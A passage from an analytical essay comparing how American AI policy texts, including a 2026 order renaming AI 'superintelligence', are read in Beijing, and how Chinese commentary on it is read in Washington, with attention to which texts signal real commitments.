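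Until September, a federal document about building superintelligence would have been a striking indicator, because agencies had little other reason to use the word. After the order, an Energy Department announcement that it had decided to build the kind of machine Bostrom described would look much like one for a better weather model. Adding the counts together won't restore that distinction.

### Dominance, with and without orders

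Other American texts were backed by more concrete policy. When the administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Trump declared that America had started the AI race and was going to win it, CIO Dive reported. The plan listed more than 90 actions for federal agencies, and Trump signed three orders within hours. One directed the commerce secretary to fund and speed up projects that need at least 100 megawatts of new power, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI Focused Executive Orders*. Another, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, gave selected packages of AI exports priority access to federal finance.

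The Genesis Mission followed in November 2025. The order launching it describes America as being in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI, according to Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*. It directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform for running experiments with AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* reported that the department had 120 days to catalogue suitable datasets. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, invoked the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at the launch, ExecutiveGov reported.

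In June 2026 Trump signed another order. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented this one, too, as a way for America to dominate. In practice, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the order set up a voluntary scheme in which the National Security Agency tests new models against a secret benchmark.

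| American text | What it ordered or funded | How to class it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's "going to win" speech, July 2025 | Nothing by itself | Propaganda |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Over 90 actions, which agencies still had to carry out | Mostly aspiration |
| Data centre order, July 2025 | Faster permits and funding for large projects | Commitment |
| Export order, July 2025 | Priority access to federal finance | Commitment |
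| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | A research platform, with deadlines, and later awards | Commitment, to AI for science |
| Testing order, June 2026 | Security agencies test models that companies volunteer | Commitment of staff, with no duty on companies |
| Renaming order, September 2026 | New wording and a draft definition | Propaganda |
| Task force, October 2026 | A report within 120 days | Aspiration, plus some officials' time |

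Bold language is not a reliable sign of a large commitment. The administration has used "dominance" or "dominate" about export finance, laboratory science and security tests, and its National Energy Dominance Council deals mainly with oil, gas and electricity. The word now conveys about as little in American official prose as "Belt and Road" does in a Chinese fisheries plan. The data centre order did more to speed up American AI than the renaming did, but an analyst who ranked the two by the boldness of their language would put the renaming first.

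None of these texts reserves chips or money for a laboratory trying to build AGI. Such commitments are the most important test in Chinese documents, and by that test these texts do not show a crash programme.

### What Beijing said in public

China's foreign ministry had to respond to the term "super intelligence" before the order was issued, because the American readout of Xi's state visit to Washington in September had already used it. On 26 September a spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the wording. The Chinese text in Lianhe Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper, uses 提法 (*tifa*) for "wording". This is the party's term for a fixed formulation, but it is also an ordinary word for how someone puts something, so the choice may mean nothing.

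Chinese officials, who are trained to negotiate over phrases, were polite about the new name without adopting it. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi "seemed to like" it, as The Straits Times noted. China's summary of the visit kept 人工智能, the usual term. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the two sides could "seek consensus" as the technology develops.

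Xinhua then reported the task force in English, putting most of the announcement back into the old vocabulary. In *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), the purpose is for the United States to keep leading the world "in AI". Xinhua's editors evidently saw a change of label and wrote for readers who would want to know what the new label referred to.

### Three Chinese readings of the new name

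The most dismissive response came from Guan Jianbin, who heads an institute for Asian and African development under a State Council research centre. In *从特朗普给AI改名说起* ("starting from Trump's renaming of AI"), published by *China Youth Daily* on 2 October, he grouped Trump's order renaming AI with the Gulf of America, the Department of War and Lake Ontario's new name. He wrote, in terms very close to economists' definition of cheap talk, that a renaming needs no debate in Congress and no real money, and that it makes news just before the midterm elections.

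Guan still thought the order had three purposes: to draw attention away from the risks of AI and so help Silicon Valley, to seize the power to define the technology, and to advertise American leadership at little expense. The first fits the American evidence well, since a Quinnipiac poll at the time found that 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI. Guan also complained that applying the scholars' word to today's systems exaggerates what they are.

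Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, agreed in a state radio interview carried by China Review News that the new name marked no real change in American strategy, but he thought it could rally investors and make larger public spending on AI easier to justify. He also inferred the task force's priorities from its membership, expecting the intelligence chief to watch rivals, the Pentagon official to push military uses, the trade regulator to look after competition, and the head of the federal personnel office to handle training.

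Liu's interpretation resembles foreigners' interpretations of the choice of lecturer at a Politburo study session, and it carries similar risks. The charter, as reported, is mostly about domestic hazards. His broader point, that the White House was raising scattered AI questions to the president's level, is better supported, since the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

Mei Yang reached the most alarming conclusion in an article of 15 October, republished by Sina, whose title translates as "From 'artificial intelligence' to 'super intelligence': the US is turning AI into a national strategic competition project". The editors present the renaming as one of several recent measures that raise the place of AI in American strategy. They have a point about the series, because the data centre and Genesis orders did move federal resources. The renaming adds nothing to that case, although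 the title leads with it.

Guan and Liu had two advantages over most Americans who read Chinese texts. The full order was public, including its definition, and they had a record of Trump's earlier renamings. Guan could see that Mexico and Canada had refused to accept the new names for their waters. Nobody has a comparable record for Chinese phrases about general AI.

These are also published Chinese texts, with the usual limits. A state newspaper can easily print an article that makes an American president look frivolous, but the security ministry may be giving the Politburo a much darker account of American intentions. Triolo thought Chinese leaders suspected the United States of racing to AGI, but he quoted no Chinese source.

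### An essay that was about something else

American readers can misread Chinese reactions to the order as easily as Chinese readers can misread the order itself. On 6 October the Chinese news site ifeng republished an essay by the scholar Jiang Yuhao from the policy journal *Wenhua Zongheng* (文化纵横), under a headline saying that Trump's "super intelligence" could not hide three awkward truths about AI. The same day, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported in English that Jiang had argued that changing the terminology would not fix AI's economic problems.

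The headline and the editors' introduction mention the order, but Jiang's own argument is about why AI has done so little for most of the economy. He describes three paradoxes: heavy investment has not raised productivity outside the technology sector, the software handles routine work but not the unspoken know-how of a factory floor, and a few big companies steer innovation towards replacing workers. He finds the productivity problem in both China and the United States, and notes that services that use information technology heavily made a negative contribution to Chinese productivity. The English account, however, describes the problem as "especially in America".

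Jiang belongs with the people in China's policy debate who want AI spread widely and cheaply. An official in Washington who saw only the English version would count him as an example of Chinese hostility to the renaming, which is less useful for understanding that debate.

### A Manhattan Project on paper

Chinese commentary took more interest in American calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Global Times' *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* appeared soon after the congressional commission recommended such a project in November 2024. The article correctly attributes the proposal to the commission, but the headline presents it as a US plan. Congress has not set up such a programme.

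A careful reader in Beijing could understandably misread these signals. Two months later, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a paper headed "Memos to the President", called for American "domination" in AGI and for moonshots modelled on the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 the energy secretary, whose department runs the laboratories that descend from the Manhattan Project, invoked it while launching Genesis. In China, a recommendation, an internal memo and a minister's speech in that order would look like a decision on its way through the drafting process.

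The steps in the American sequence were less closely connected than that. A private think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, published the memo, and anyone may address a memo to the president. Genesis is a programme for using AI in science. The earlier papers may have made the comparison with the Manhattan Project fashionable, but Wright could have thought of it without them when speaking about national laboratories.

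### Who is talking, and who decides

An outsider reading American texts can easily assume that the people who talk most about superintelligence have the most authority. They include company executives, lobbyists and candidates, all of whom have audiences other than foreign governments. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist quoted in The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, said developers have every interest in calling their products "super, hyper, superior and whatnot". By contrast, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, used the word in its strict sense in a November essay warning that people might not keep control of superintelligence, but VOA reported the essay in an article that used "SI" for everything.

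Politicians add to the confusion. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence, while Representative Ted Lieu has promised that Congress will use the term only for systems that come close to deserving it. Trump has called people who still write "artificial intelligence" the enemy. The day after he signed his order, California's governor signed one telling state agencies to keep the old term. An analyst could find quotations to support the claim that America was about to build superintelligence or that it was about to ban it.

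Chinese official texts pose the opposite problem. Outsiders can mistake ritual repetition for conviction, because a provincial governor who disliked one of Xi's phrases would not sign an order against it.

American federal agencies under the renaming order have behaved much like Chinese provinces, putting the phrase at the top of the page and otherwise carrying on as before. The difference is that a Newsweek reporter could compare the agencies' websites and publish the results, quoting critics by name. Empty slogans are quicker to expose in Washington, which is one reason Chinese readers judged this one so accurately.

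An analyst in Beijing could rightly dismiss the renaming as theatre but wrongly conclude that America isn't racing to build AGI. The main American effort is in companies, which spend far more on it than the government does and began without any instruction from the president. Company accounts, power contracts and congressional appropriations bills would be better evidence. Even these are incomplete, because Washington keeps part of its military and intelligence spending secret, as it did with the Manhattan Project.
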